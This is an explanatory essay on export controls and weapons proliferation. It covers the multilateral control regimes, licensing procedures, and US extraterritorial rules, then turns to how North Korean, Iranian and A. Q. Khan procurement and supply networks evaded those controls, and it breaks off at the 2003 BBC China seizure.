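# How Weapons-Relevant Technology Keeps Spreading Despite Export Controls, and What That Implies for AI

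## Export controls and the regimes that coordinate them

An export control is a law that forbids anyone to send certain goods, software or technical information out of a country without a government licence. These controls cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and weapons uses. A corrosion-resistant pump, for instance, can be used to make pesticides or nerve agents. The main aim is to slow proliferation, the spread of weapons and the means to make them to states or groups that do not have them. The term refers primarily to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that deliver them, but writers now also use it for drones and other conventional arms.

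Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that export controls traditionally apply to every recipient, whereas sanctions target a particular state or end user to change its behaviour. They add that the aims of the two have become harder to tell apart. Export controls still treat some destinations more strictly than others. A German firm can send most listed dual-use items to Canada under a standing EU-wide permission. To send the same item to a country with a suspected missile programme, it must submit a separate application, which may well be refused.

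A licence requirement still allows exports that the government approves. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of supplier governments, presents its controls as a way for suppliers to sell technology with some confidence that nobody will divert it to a weapons programme. Diversion means moving an item from its declared end user or use to an unauthorised one, and most of the licensing procedure exists to prevent it.

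### A machine tool, from order to decision

A hypothetical order illustrates the procedure. A trading firm abroad orders a computer-controlled milling machine from a German manufacturer and says a local factory will use it to make turbine blades for power stations. The steps that follow are roughly those of the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation, and most supplier countries have similar ones.

The company first checks whether the machine is on the control list, which names the items that need a licence to export. Control lists often use technical thresholds. For machine tools, these include how many axes the machine can move in coordination and how precisely it returns to a given position. Turbine blades require that sort of precision, as do some parts of missiles and of the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Thresholds are very practical because an engineer with the data sheet can tell whether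 the machine is on the list without knowing anything about the buyer. However, two machines of almost equal quality can fall on opposite sides of a threshold.

Suppose this one is over it. The company applies to the national licensing authority, in Germany the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control, and sends the contract, the technical data and the names of the parties to the sale. The officials care most about the end user, the person or body that will finally use the machine. Here that is the factory, and the trading firm is only the buyer. So the company also obtains an end-user certificate. *Illicit technology transfers to countries of concern*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes this as a document that identifies the final recipient and the intended use, and certifies that the recipient does not mean to pass the goods on.

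The officials then have to decide whether to believe it. They need to know whether the factory exists and makes turbine blades, whether a factory of that size needs such a precise machine, whether its owners also supply the army, and whether another government has already turned the customer down. Some of the answers come from embassies and intelligence services, and some from other supplier governments. According to SIPRI, these governments tell each other about licence denials and attempted illicit purchases. The authority can grant the licence, refuse it, or grant it with conditions, such as requiring the machine to stay at the stated address. In the United States, applications go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs dual-use export controls. The departments of Defense, State and Energy may also review them, and a 1995 executive order gives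 the government 90 days to settle a case or refer it to the president.

Suppose instead that the machine falls just short of the threshold. The company could ordinarily ship it without a licence. But a catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows of a weapons or other prohibited use, or hears of one from the authorities. Under the EU regulation, a company that knows of such a use must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. The MTCR has required all its members to have a catch-all control since 2003. Whether an unlisted machine needs a licence therefore depends on what the exporter or the authorities know about the customer, whereas a listed machine needs one whoever buys it.

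Some years later, the factory may want to re-export the machine by selling it to a firm in a third country. Germany has no inspectors at the factory, so control depends on the promise in the certificate, any licence condition that requires German consent, and the export law of the country where the machine is located. Goods are also often transshipped, meaning that they pass through another country on the way to their destination, and that country may require a permit.

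### Goods, information and skill

An order for a milling machine usually also includes software, manuals, perhaps programs for cutting blades, and a week or two of operator training by an engineer from abroad. Customs officers can hold the machine while colleagues check the papers, but the programs can cross the border as an e-mail attachment.

Export controls cover technical information as well as goods, even when it is sent as an attachment. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the supplier group for conventional arms, defines controlled technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed product, including technical data and technical assistance. Broad exemptions cover published information, basic scientific research, and the minimum information a customer needs to install, run and repair a licensed machine. Controlled technology outside these exemptions needs a licence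 even if no goods cross a border. Passing it on by file, conversation, training or employment is usually called intangible technology transfer. American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

Skill is harder to fit into export controls. Part of what a good machinist knows is tacit knowledge, which is learned by practice and cannot be fully conveyed in written instructions. Controls can cover the teaching of it, since technical assistance includes training and consultancy. But nobody can set a threshold for skill as they can for a machine's accuracy, and no licence condition can remove a skill once a person has learned it.

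### Five groups of suppliers

Blocking a German company's export achieves little if a competitor in Switzerland or Japan fills the order a month later. Supplier states have therefore formed multilateral export control regimes. These are informal groups that agree on common control lists and guidelines, which each member applies through its own laws.

The oldest of these regimes, the Zangger Committee, grew out of a phrase in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Parties to the treaty may supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to states without nuclear weapons only if the material comes under safeguards, the accounting and inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty does not define which equipment is "especially designed or prepared". In 1971,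 fifteen states began meeting in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on what the phrase covered. As the Zangger Committee (2026) recounts in a paper for the treaty's review conference, they produced a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers the demand for safeguards. Members have kept adding detail to the list, for example on gas centrifuges in 1984, and last revised it in November 2025.

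The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. It has a trigger list too, and in 1992 it added a list of dual-use items with nuclear applications, including machine tools. Other supplier groups formed to control exports related to chemical and biological weapons, then missiles, then conventional arms. The membership figures below come from the Zangger Committee, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), the Australia Group (2026), the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement themselves.

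| Regime | Founded | Subject | Current membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | 1971 | Nuclear material and equipment that require safeguards under the NPT | 39 states |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear items, and dual-use items with nuclear applications | 48 states |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemicals, biological agents and equipment usable for chemical or biological weapons | 42 states and the EU |
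| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, with their parts and technology | 35 states |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and related dual-use items | 42 states |

Many countries belong to several of the groups. The United States, Germany and Japan belong to all five, and Russia to all except the Australia Group. China belongs only to the two nuclear groups. India has joined the three non-nuclear groups since 2016 but remains outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Many accounts, including Bromley and Maletta's, list only four regimes, leaving out the Zangger Committee.

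Wassenaar's predecessor was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies embargoed strategic goods to the Soviet bloc and China during the Cold War. A member that wanted to make an exceptional sale needed the others' agreement. In November 1993 CoCom's 17 members decided that its East–West focus no longer made sense, and they closed it on 31 March 1994. They kept applying its lists nationally until a successor was ready. By July 1996 that successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 33 founding members, including Russia. It describes itself as directed against no state or group of states, and it gives members no say over one another's sales, since the decision to permit a transfer is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State".

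### Political promises and a legal duty

None of the five regimes is a treaty. To put their agreement into effect, the Zangger Committee's members exchanged notes in which each declared that it would apply the common understandings through its own legislation. Most also wrote identical letters to the head of the IAEA. According to the committee's early history, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), the understandings "have no status in international law". The other regimes rest on the same kind of promise, and a state that breaks it may upset its partners but does not violate a treaty. The MTCR has no provisions for verifying compliance, and its members discuss any doubts bilaterally.

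The regimes decide by consensus, so a single member can block a change to a control list, as Russia has done at Wassenaar, according to SIPRI (2026). Consensus is required for lists, guidelines and the admission of members, but not for licences. If Germany wants to approve the milling machine, no other member can veto the sale.

The regimes place different obligations on members over individual sales. An MTCR member considering exporting a listed item must first consult any partner that has notified the group of a refusal to supply it, a rule known as "no undercut". Wassenaar members report twice a year on their arms transfers to countries outside the group, and on transfers and refusals of certain dual-use items to those countries, but one member's refusal does not bind the others. The MTCR also has the strictest guidelines on what to approve. Its members are to presume that they will refuse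 exports of complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and of their major subsystems, whatever the stated purpose. They may never export the factories that make these items. They decide on less sensitive items case by case.

A regime's decision affects an exporter only once it enters national law, which can take a while. The Nuclear Suppliers Group publishes list changes on its website after each annual meeting and sends them to the IAEA for official publication every three years, and each government chooses which of the two dates to act on. In the EU, the European Commission updates a common list. *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the Commission's September 2026 update included decisions that Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had reached during 2025.

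The Australia Group (2025) has grown from fifteen members to nearly three times as many, and many countries outside it also use its lists in their own law. In 2025, Albania and Montenegro formally declared that they would adhere to its rules without joining, the first states to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015.

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, is binding on every state, including those that belong to no export control regime. It requires them to maintain "appropriate effective" controls over items usable for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. These controls must cover export, transit, transshipment and re-export, and include checks on end users. The Council was mainly concerned with terrorists and other non-state actors. The resolution does not cover conventional arms. It prescribes no control list and gives each government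 considerable freedom to decide which controls are appropriate and effective.

### American controls beyond American borders

Most countries' export controls apply mainly to what leaves their own territory, but American controls continue to apply to American-made items after they change hands abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Bureau of Industry and Security to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) cites the act as its legal basis. A Malaysian owner who wants to sell an American-made machine to a buyer in a third country may therefore need a licence from Washington.

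Goods made elsewhere can come under the same rules, sometimes because of their parts. BIS treats a whole foreign product as subject to its regulations if controlled American components make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations. The German milling machine could therefore need an American licence as well as a German one if its American controller and sensors are valuable enough.

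The foreign direct product rule reaches further, and can apply to an item with no American parts if a manufacturer made it directly from certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of such technology. Each version of the rule covers only specified technologies and specified products, destinations or customers. The rule gives the United States unusual leverage in semiconductors because chip factories around the world depend on American design software and production tools. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that also extends BIS's controls on AI chips to some data centres abroad.

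The Entity List restricts exports by customer, whereas these rules restrict them by item. BIS began the list in 1997, and it names foreign companies, institutes and individuals whose activities the US government considers a threat to its national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to supply a listed party with an item under American jurisdiction needs a licence if that party's entry requires one. Many entries cover every item subject to the regulations, including ordinary goods that appear on no control list, and many state a presumption that BIS will refuse the licence. The requirement applies to foreign sellers too, whether the listed party is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. The list resembles a sanction because it names its targets, but it operates through licensing.

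The Entity List covers a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company only if BIS names it, although an exporter who knows of the connection is supposed to take extra care that the goods do not end up with the parent. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would apply the restrictions automatically to any company that listed parties own by 50 per cent or more. It suspended the rule that November and has since extended the suspension until 10 January 2027.

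## How a procurement network buys a controlled item

In the milling-machine example, the licensing officials had to work out whether the turbine-blade factory was real. A procurement network is the group of agents, brokers and companies that buys abroad for a weapons programme. Its work includes making such a factory look real and finding sellers who will not ask whether it is.

Most public knowledge of these networks comes from prosecutions, seizures, sanctions notices and UN investigations, so it overrepresents purchases that somebody noticed. Daniel Salisbury warns in *Shopping For Mass Destruction* (2024), a study of North Korea for the London think tank RUSI, that the companies visible in open sources are probably only a small share of those involved, and that some may already be inactive.

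### The steps of a purchase

A purchase starts when a weapons programme's engineers need something their country cannot make well enough. One government told UN investigators, for example, that North Korea had trouble producing speciality steels and aluminium in the quantity and quality it wanted. Exporters, banks and customs officers see only the resulting order, which may not be for anything on a control list. Brewer (2018), in *The Financing of Nuclear and Other Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation*, cites UN data suggesting that perhaps 10 per cent of shipments to Iran's nuclear and missile programmes included listed goods. The rest were largely standard industrial items. A programme may also settle for a component just below a control threshold and accept that it is more likely to fail. Governments then lose control over the sale, along with the information a licence application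 would have given them about what the programme needs and who buys for it.

The network then picks a seller. According to Salisbury, North Korean agents favour distributors, second-hand dealers, business-to-business websites and firms that are new to exporting. A distributor often knows less than the manufacturer about what a product can do, and has less reputation to lose because the product doesn't carry its name. The inquiry looks ordinary to the distributor, and the manufacturer may never learn of it.

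The inquiry often comes from a front company, a firm that places orders while hiding the real end user. In 2013 US authorities arrested a Taiwanese businessman and his US-based son. They accused the son of setting up an American company to help send his father hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of machine tools for re-export to North Korea. A Taiwanese court had already indicted the father over similar exports. A manufacturer selling to a firm like the son's would see a domestic customer and might not think of export controls. The seller and the bank can look up the firm's registration and compare its name with sanctions lists, but neither check shows whom the firm is buying for.

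If the exporter or the licensing authority asks about the end user, the network supplies a false statement. Dual-use goods have genuine civilian uses, so the statement can give the exporter a believable purpose on paper. In 2011 North Korea obtained heavy trucks from China, supposedly for the lumber industry, and in 2012 six of them carried missiles in a parade in Pyongyang. Licensing officials can investigate the stated use, but a customs officer at the port usually knows only that the papers are in order.

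Many networks send the goods to a third country first. When that country is China, an order from a company there attracts little attention from a Japanese or German compliance officer, who sees exports to China every day. The customs officer in the exporting country sees a shipment to a permitted destination, and the bank sees a payment from there. What happens next depends partly on whether the goods are re-exported or transshipped. Salisbury (2018), in *Exploring the use of 'third countries' in proliferation networks*, distinguishes re-exported goods, which enter the third country's customs area and leave again, from transshipped goods, which never enter it. Transshipped goods may be repacked in a free-trade zone under lighter licensing requirements, so local customs officers may learn very little about them.

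The network usually pays through ordinary banks because reputable manufacturers expect it. The bank can see the payer, the recipient and the amount, but it may have no description of the goods and no way to identify the end user.

In the last step, the goods travel from the hub to the weapons programme. The original exporter has been paid and has no part in this step. A customs officer sees a container and a declaration, which may list the goods only as "machinery" or "spare parts". North Korean agents have also hidden goods under similar items that need no licence. In the early 1990s, intelligence reports described couriers carrying strategic goods by hand from Macau to North Korea.

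Glenn Anderson, in *Points of Deception* (2016), argues that in every illicit purchase, someone obscures the true end use or end user at one or more points. Where this happens matters because people later in the chain can act honestly on false information. If a front company lies to an exporter, the exporter repeats the lie in a licence application, and the bank and the shipping agent work from the same false documents. If the exporter is a willing partner, the deception starts later, and questioning the exporter more closely may not uncover it.

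### What a bank can see

Brewer, formerly the financial expert on the UN's Iran panel, divides proliferation finance into three stages: a state raises money, moves it into the international financial system, and pays for goods and transport. Money launderers want their own money back in a form they can spend, but a weapons programme's money goes to a manufacturer, often a reputable one. This makes the final payment hard to distinguish from legitimate trade.

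A letter of credit gives banks more to check than an open-account sale does. Under a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay once the seller presents agreed documents, such as an invoice and transport papers, whereas in an open-account sale the buyer wires the money under an agreement with the seller. More than half of the cases in a 2008 report by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, involved letters of credit. Only a small minority did in a 2017 collection by Project Alpha, a research group at King's College London, and none of its North Korean cases involved trade finance of this kind. The networks may have been avoiding scrutiny, but legitimate traders have also been using letters of credit less, and Brewer acknowledges that the data may be inadequate.

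Project Alpha's warning signs include cash payments for industrial goods, roundabout shipping routes, and highly technical goods going to places with little technology. Few banks look for these patterns. Most check customers and transactions against lists of sanctioned names, which is generally all that regulators require.

A state under financial sanctions also has to hide where its money comes from. Its companies may keep ledgers of what they owe one another and settle accounts between themselves, so that less money crosses a border. They may also make payments through another company's bank account, so that the other company is the named customer. Singapore prosecuted a local ship's agent, Chinpo Shipping, for processing payments for a North Korean shipping company through its own account at the Bank of China.

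### A trading company in Dandong

Dandong is a Chinese city connected to North Korea by a bridge over the Yalu River. Ma Xiaohong, a Chinese businesswoman, oversaw a network that included Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development, a trading company in the city. In an internal presentation from 2010, the company said it handled 20 per cent of trade between China and North Korea. According to trade data cited by Salisbury, the network accounted for $532 million of that trade between 2011 and 2015.

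North Korea needed industrial materials as well as everyday commodities, and the network bought dual-use goods such as aluminium ingots, aluminium oxide and a tungsten compound. China was both a source of supply and the transit country, so the network did not have to persuade a distant manufacturer that a fictitious factory was real. American prosecutors alleged that the company instead disguised the payments, using many front companies and a dual-ledger system to give North Korea access to the US financial system. An American bank handling such a payment would have seen the front company but not the North Korean party behind it.

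Such networks also sold North Korean goods in China and used the proceeds to buy supplies, which reduced the need to move money out of North Korea. A RUSI study of the 150 leading Chinese exporters to North Korea found that trucks and other motor vehicles carried 93.4 per cent of their shipments. A customs officer at the Dandong bridge would have seen the cargo and known it was going to North Korea, but not necessarily which organisation there would receive it.

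The United States indicted the company and sought the forfeiture of $74 million. It also sought $4.08 million from a second Dandong network. A confidential source had told investigators that this network's main company imported nearly $700 million of North Korean coal between 2013 and 2017, so the claim came to less than 1 per cent of the reported trade. Because turnover is much larger than profit, these figures do not show what share of their profits the networks stood to lose.

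### Why firms take part

Ian Stewart and Daniel Salisbury sort participants by their knowledge and attitude. "Innocent" firms know the export rules and believe they have followed them. "Ignorant" firms do not understand the rules or the danger. "Indifferent" firms know a sale is probably wrong but do not care. "Ideological" suppliers know what they are doing, and either want the weapons programme to succeed or consider the non-proliferation rules unfair. A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose supply network the next section covers, expressed such views.

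Even a careful firm can be deceived into supplying a controlled item. An article from the Arms Control Association observes that full compliance does not always keep goods from countries under sanctions. Other exporters have interpreted the law in their own favour. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, from exportcontrols.info, describes how the West German firm H+H Metalform did this in the 1980s with a rule on machines "specially designed" for making weapons. Its officials and consultants argued that one of its metal-forming machines was merely dual-use because it could in theory do civilian work. Germany controlled dual-use machines only weakly at the time, and firms could often export them without a licence.

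Profit can motivate a firm in any of these groups, and sometimes it motivates an employee more than the company. In 2007 NORINCO, a large Chinese state-owned arms manufacturer, was concerned about its position abroad and told American diplomats that it was giving up sales to Iran. According to the embassy's cable, a salesman responsible for that trade was angry at losing his bonuses and made trouble until the company's president stepped in.

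Salisbury has used criminology to ask whether punishment would deter such suppliers. A rational seller would weigh the profit from a sale against the likelihood and severity of a penalty. The penalty can be severe. In January 2016, an American court sentenced a Chinese national to nine years in prison for providing American goods to Iran's nuclear programme. However, research on other crimes suggests that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its severity, and export-control offenders are unlikely to be caught. Salisbury therefore puts more hope in removing opportunities for illicit trade than in longer sentences. This seems right for the innocent and the ignorant, who do not think they are committing a crime. It is hard to tell how many suppliers belong in those groups, since anyone caught has a reason to claim ignorance.

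### Why networks choose particular hubs

Salisbury, who studied three procurement cases involving Malaysia, concludes that a country's level of development and the network's personal connections were often as important as lax regulation. The Khan network had centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, and Iranian and North Korean agents used companies there too. The common explanation, that networks send goods through countries with weak export controls, also seems to fit, since Malaysia passed a comprehensive Strategic Trade Act only in 2010.

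In the Iranian case, groups of trading companies sought American, European and Japanese goods. In 2009 American prosecutors charged Majid Kakavand and a Malaysian company, Evertop Services, over exports to Iran. Such a business needs suppliers willing to ship to Malaysia, banks that can receive foreign payments, and regular transport to Iran. One American indictment lists an Iran Air flight number. In 2014 another trader, Nicholas Kaiga, pleaded guilty in the United States to sending aluminium tubes to Iran through Malaysia.

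The North Korean case involved sales of military goods as well as procurement. UN investigators linked a firm called Pan Systems Pyongyang to front companies in Malaysia, China and Hong Kong, one of which marketed military radios under the name Glocom. Officials of North Korea's main arms dealer, the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation, travelled to Malaysia between 2012 and 2015, so the country evidently remained useful to them despite the new export law.

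All three cases come from one country, so they cannot show how much weak controls matter. To judge that, we would need to compare it with similar countries that had stricter laws, or with lax ones that the networks ignored. Project Alpha's study of 122 Iranian procurement cases allows a rough comparison. China appeared in 38 cases, the United Arab Emirates in 13, the United States in six, Austria in five and Spain in four. Malaysia appeared in three, plus two shared with Singapore. A lack of export controls probably does not explain the counts for the United States, Austria and Spain. They have goods that Iran wanted, though they may also be better at detecting illicit purchases, which would inflate their numbers.

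Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) helps explain why trade matters. It distinguishes aid-based sanctions busting, which governments largely direct, from trade-based sanctions busting, in which companies keep doing business with a sanctioned country because it is profitable. Dubai, with its old commercial ties to Iran, is a leading example of the trade-based kind. Salisbury considers weapons procurement a distinct activity but finds that its hubs resemble those of ordinary sanctions busting. In a busy trading centre, a procurement agent can find shippers, banks and contacts, and a shipment of machine parts attracts little attention. Weak controls make such a place more attractive, but many countries with weak controls play almost no part in this trade.

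### North Korea's buyers since 2017

Salisbury finds that North Korea's network is concentrated in China and Russia, where its agents run little risk of punishment. Tens of agents, perhaps more than a hundred, may be abroad at any one time. Some represent state trading companies and others are diplomats. In June 2023 the United States sanctioned a married couple in Beijing. It identified the husband as a representative of the academy that develops North Korea's missiles. The wife, officially an embassy diplomat, had allegedly helped order bearings for missile production.

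The quantities can be large. In early 2021 a North Korean agent allegedly oversaw at least four orders that included more than 80 tonnes of a type of stainless steel used in missiles. O Yong Ho, a commercial counsellor at North Korea's embassy in Moscow, allegedly tried to buy 3,000 tons of submarine steel for more than $10 million. He reportedly brought a delegation to inspect the steel in 2016 and planned to send it by rail to the North Korean border.

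Salisbury concludes that North Korea now needs fewer things from abroad than it once did. It can probably make most specifically nuclear goods itself, and Chinese firms can supply most, if not all, of the dual-use ones. Agents still look for American, European and Japanese products, partly for their quality, and investigators have found Western electronics in North Korean missiles fired at Ukraine. But one expert told Salisbury that Western goods "are not make or break for the programme". Salisbury still favours controls because they can slow production, raise prices and provide intelligence. The evidence is much better for missiles than for the nuclear programme, where seizures have been rare.

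Monitoring has since become harder. The UN panel that documented many of these cases ended on 30 April 2024, after Russia vetoed its renewal. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that some Council members seem to regard the team as less authoritative than a body with a UN mandate.

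The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's first report, in May 2025, found that Russia had sent air defence systems to North Korea during 2024, while North Korea had sent missiles and artillery to Russia. When a government supplies the equipment itself, the buyer doesn't need a front company or a false end-use statement. Salisbury had warned a year earlier that open access to Russian suppliers would greatly benefit North Korea. In October 2026, the European Union sanctioned North Koreans and Russian entities for allegedly contributing to North Korea's weapons programmes (Reddy, 2026, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*).

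The second report, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), was about cybercrime and updates Brewer's account of payment. In 2018 Brewer knew of no case of proliferation finance that involved virtual currencies. The 2025 report found that North Korean officials had used stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, in procurement-related deals for military equipment and raw materials such as copper, which is used in making munitions. Banks are still involved when thieves convert stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and the team identified at least fifteen Chinese banks that North Korea had used to launder funds from thefts or overseas IT work.

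The sums have grown quickly. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) records that the team counted at least $1.19 billion in stolen cryptocurrency in 2024, and that the US government put the 2025 total at more than $2 billion. Reddy's *FBI confirms North Korea behind record $6.36B Binance crypto heist* (2026) reports the FBI's finding that North Korean hackers stole over $6 billion from the exchange Binance in late October 2026. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that labour abroad brought in another $450 million to $800 million in 2025. These figures cover only income, not how much of it was spent on weapons or which goods it bought. But the submarine steel would have cost little more than $10 million, so finding a willing seller is probably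 harder for the network than finding the money.

### Recovery after exposure

Governments have exposed many of these companies and agents, but the buying has continued. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Aaron Arnold, 2017) argues that export-control policy neglects what drives networks to adapt, and so leaves governments reacting to methods already in use. Arnold proposes studying which features of a network and its surroundings protect it from disruption and which make it vulnerable.

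Procurement networks are resilient partly because a new firm can take over the orders as long as the people and their suppliers remain. Yun Ho-Jin went to Vienna in 1986 as a North Korean diplomat accredited to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and built a network of business contacts in Europe. After North Korea left the agency in 1994, he used those contacts to set up a trading company in Beijing, Namchongang. The UN sanctioned the company in 2009. In 2013 and 2016, a man working for related entities bought pressure transducers, which can be used in uranium enrichment, from a Chinese company.

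Networks can also change how they pay and where they buy. Before 2011, the Syrian centre thought to develop the country's chemical weapons and missiles ordered goods through front companies and paid through firms in tax havens. Brewer recounts that, after American and European sanctions hit many of the front companies, the centre gave Syrian businessmen cash to buy the goods. After further sanctions, it directed businessmen to extend their existing networks abroad, particularly to Chinese suppliers. Slow enforcement gives networks time to adapt. UN sanctions on North Korea require states to freeze listed parties' assets immediately, usually taken to mean within hours, but many countries cannot act that fast.

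Adapting creates new problems for the network, though. Extra intermediaries have to be paid, cash is awkward to move, and a replacement supplier may be worse than the original. Governments can also make it harder to keep agents abroad. In 2019 a UN member state reported that North Korea had fewer procurement agents overseas than before. Those who remained were concentrating on critical missile components, dual-use goods and items just below the control thresholds.

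## How supplier networks sell and survive exposure

A network built to buy for a weapons programme can also sell. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, built a network to supply Pakistan's uranium-enrichment plant, then used it to sell enrichment equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Li Fangwei, a Chinese businessman also known as Karl Lee, allegedly sold materials and components to Iran's missile programme from the port city of Dalian. Publicity alone did not stop either man. Western newspapers were naming Khan in reports on Pakistan's secret purchases by 1978, a quarter of a century before his arrest. The United States sanctioned Li's first company in 2004, and prosecutors allege that an associate was still supplying Iran in 2022.

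### From buyer to seller

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in the kind of uranium that bombs need. Each machine achieves very little, so an enrichment plant links thousands of them. Khan learned the technology at FDO, a Dutch engineering firm he joined in 1972. FDO was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment consortium. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a report for Norway's defence research establishment, recounts that he visited Urenco's plant without clearance within a week of starting work. In 1974 he had 16 days of unsupervised access to documents on the newest German centrifuges, which his employers had asked him to translate.

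In September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, A. Q. Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. He left for Pakistan in December 1975. According to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005), he took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. Pakistan could not make most of the parts, but it now knew which companies to approach. Two Dutch companies delivered 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes, the spinning part of a centrifuge. The Dutch government had asked them not to, but it had no export ban to invoke.

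Even with these purchases, the plant at Kahuta was not fully operational until 1984. Breivik and Toft attribute the delay partly to technical problems that Pakistan could not solve by buying more, and partly to political pressure that led engineers to put speed before precision.

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Pakistan was also moving from its first centrifuge model, the P-1, to a faster one, the P-2. Khan therefore had surplus machines, tested drawings and suppliers happy to sell more, so exporting must have cost him little extra at first. Western intelligence services were watching him but thought he was working only for Pakistan.

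Iran became Khan's first major customer in about 1987, when it received drawings and sample centrifuges. In 1994 and 1995 it received two containers of used centrifuges for about $3 million. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary who claimed to represent Khan offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports, based on documents that UN inspectors found, that Iraqi officials suspected a sting and asked for a sample. The officials later told inspectors that they never received one.

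Much less is known about what Khan supplied to North Korea. Salisbury's *AQ Khan Redux?* (RUSI, 2023) puts the delivery at around two dozen centrifuges in about 2000. Khan's laboratory was also getting help with missiles from North Korea, and many investigators suspect a barter deal. North Korea denies buying enrichment technology from him.

Khan made little effort to hide what he could supply. Starting in 1987, his laboratory published papers on centrifuge design with details that Western governments kept classified. At an arms fair in Karachi in 2000, its staff reportedly handed out brochures for nuclear technology and told a journalist that the government had approved everything in them for export. Pakistani intelligence later denied that the brochures were authentic.

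### An order for a million parts

Libya first approached Khan in 1997 and bought 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges, along with parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two P-2s as demonstration models, and around that time it ordered 10,000. Each P-2 has roughly 100 parts, so the order required about a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that the finished plant could have produced enough uranium for more than ten weapons a year. The network also sold Libya a nuclear weapon design and most of a workshop for making more centrifuges.

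Pakistan's surplus could not fill an order of this size. Forden's *Avoiding Enrichment* describes Khan as more a broker than a supplier, since he provided designs and specifications while his contacts in other countries provided most of the hardware. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, organised much of the work. Investigators later identified at least six workshops in Europe, Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, each specialising in certain parts.

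One was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, in Malaysia. In December 2001 Tahir signed a $13 million contract with the company for 25,000 aluminium components, about 2.5 per cent of the parts in the Libyan order. A company in Singapore supplied the aluminium as tubes and bars, and SCOPE machined them. The finished parts went to trading companies in Dubai, where the network repackaged them and sent them to Libya.

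With the work divided this way, few suppliers saw enough to recognise a centrifuge. The aluminium was a common, low-strength kind. SCOPE's representatives said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. Malaysian police accepted this, reasoning that nobody could identify the device for certain without seeing a large part of the assembly. American officials reportedly had doubts. Customs officers also had limited information, since they could inspect only what crossed their own country's border. Forden argues that someone comparing shipping and banking documents from several countries might have found the connection, and proposes an international auditing body to make such comparisons.

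Buying from the network had drawbacks for Libya too. One of the two demonstration machines lacked a coating it needed to run on uranium gas. Salisbury adds that some goods were so poor that Khan had to send replacements. The goods were also expensive. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, recalled that the agency told the Libyans it thought Khan had charged them $100 million, and they replied that they thought the price was $200 million.

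By the end of 2003 Libya had many P-2 components but could not assemble a complete machine, because none of the special steel rotor tubes had arrived. Albright and Hinderstein nevertheless believe that Libya could have been producing significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the end of that decade if the network had remained hidden. That seems optimistic, because the network had yet to deliver one of the hardest parts and much of the equipment in Libya had barely left its packing crates.

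### The *BBC China*

On 4 October 2003 the *BBC China*, a German ship on its way to Libya, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. American and British intelligence had tracked a shipment from Malaysia through Dubai and onto the ship. According to one account that Salisbury cites, officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload, and American military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse. The containers held thousands of centrifuge parts, the fourth shipment from the SCOPE factory.

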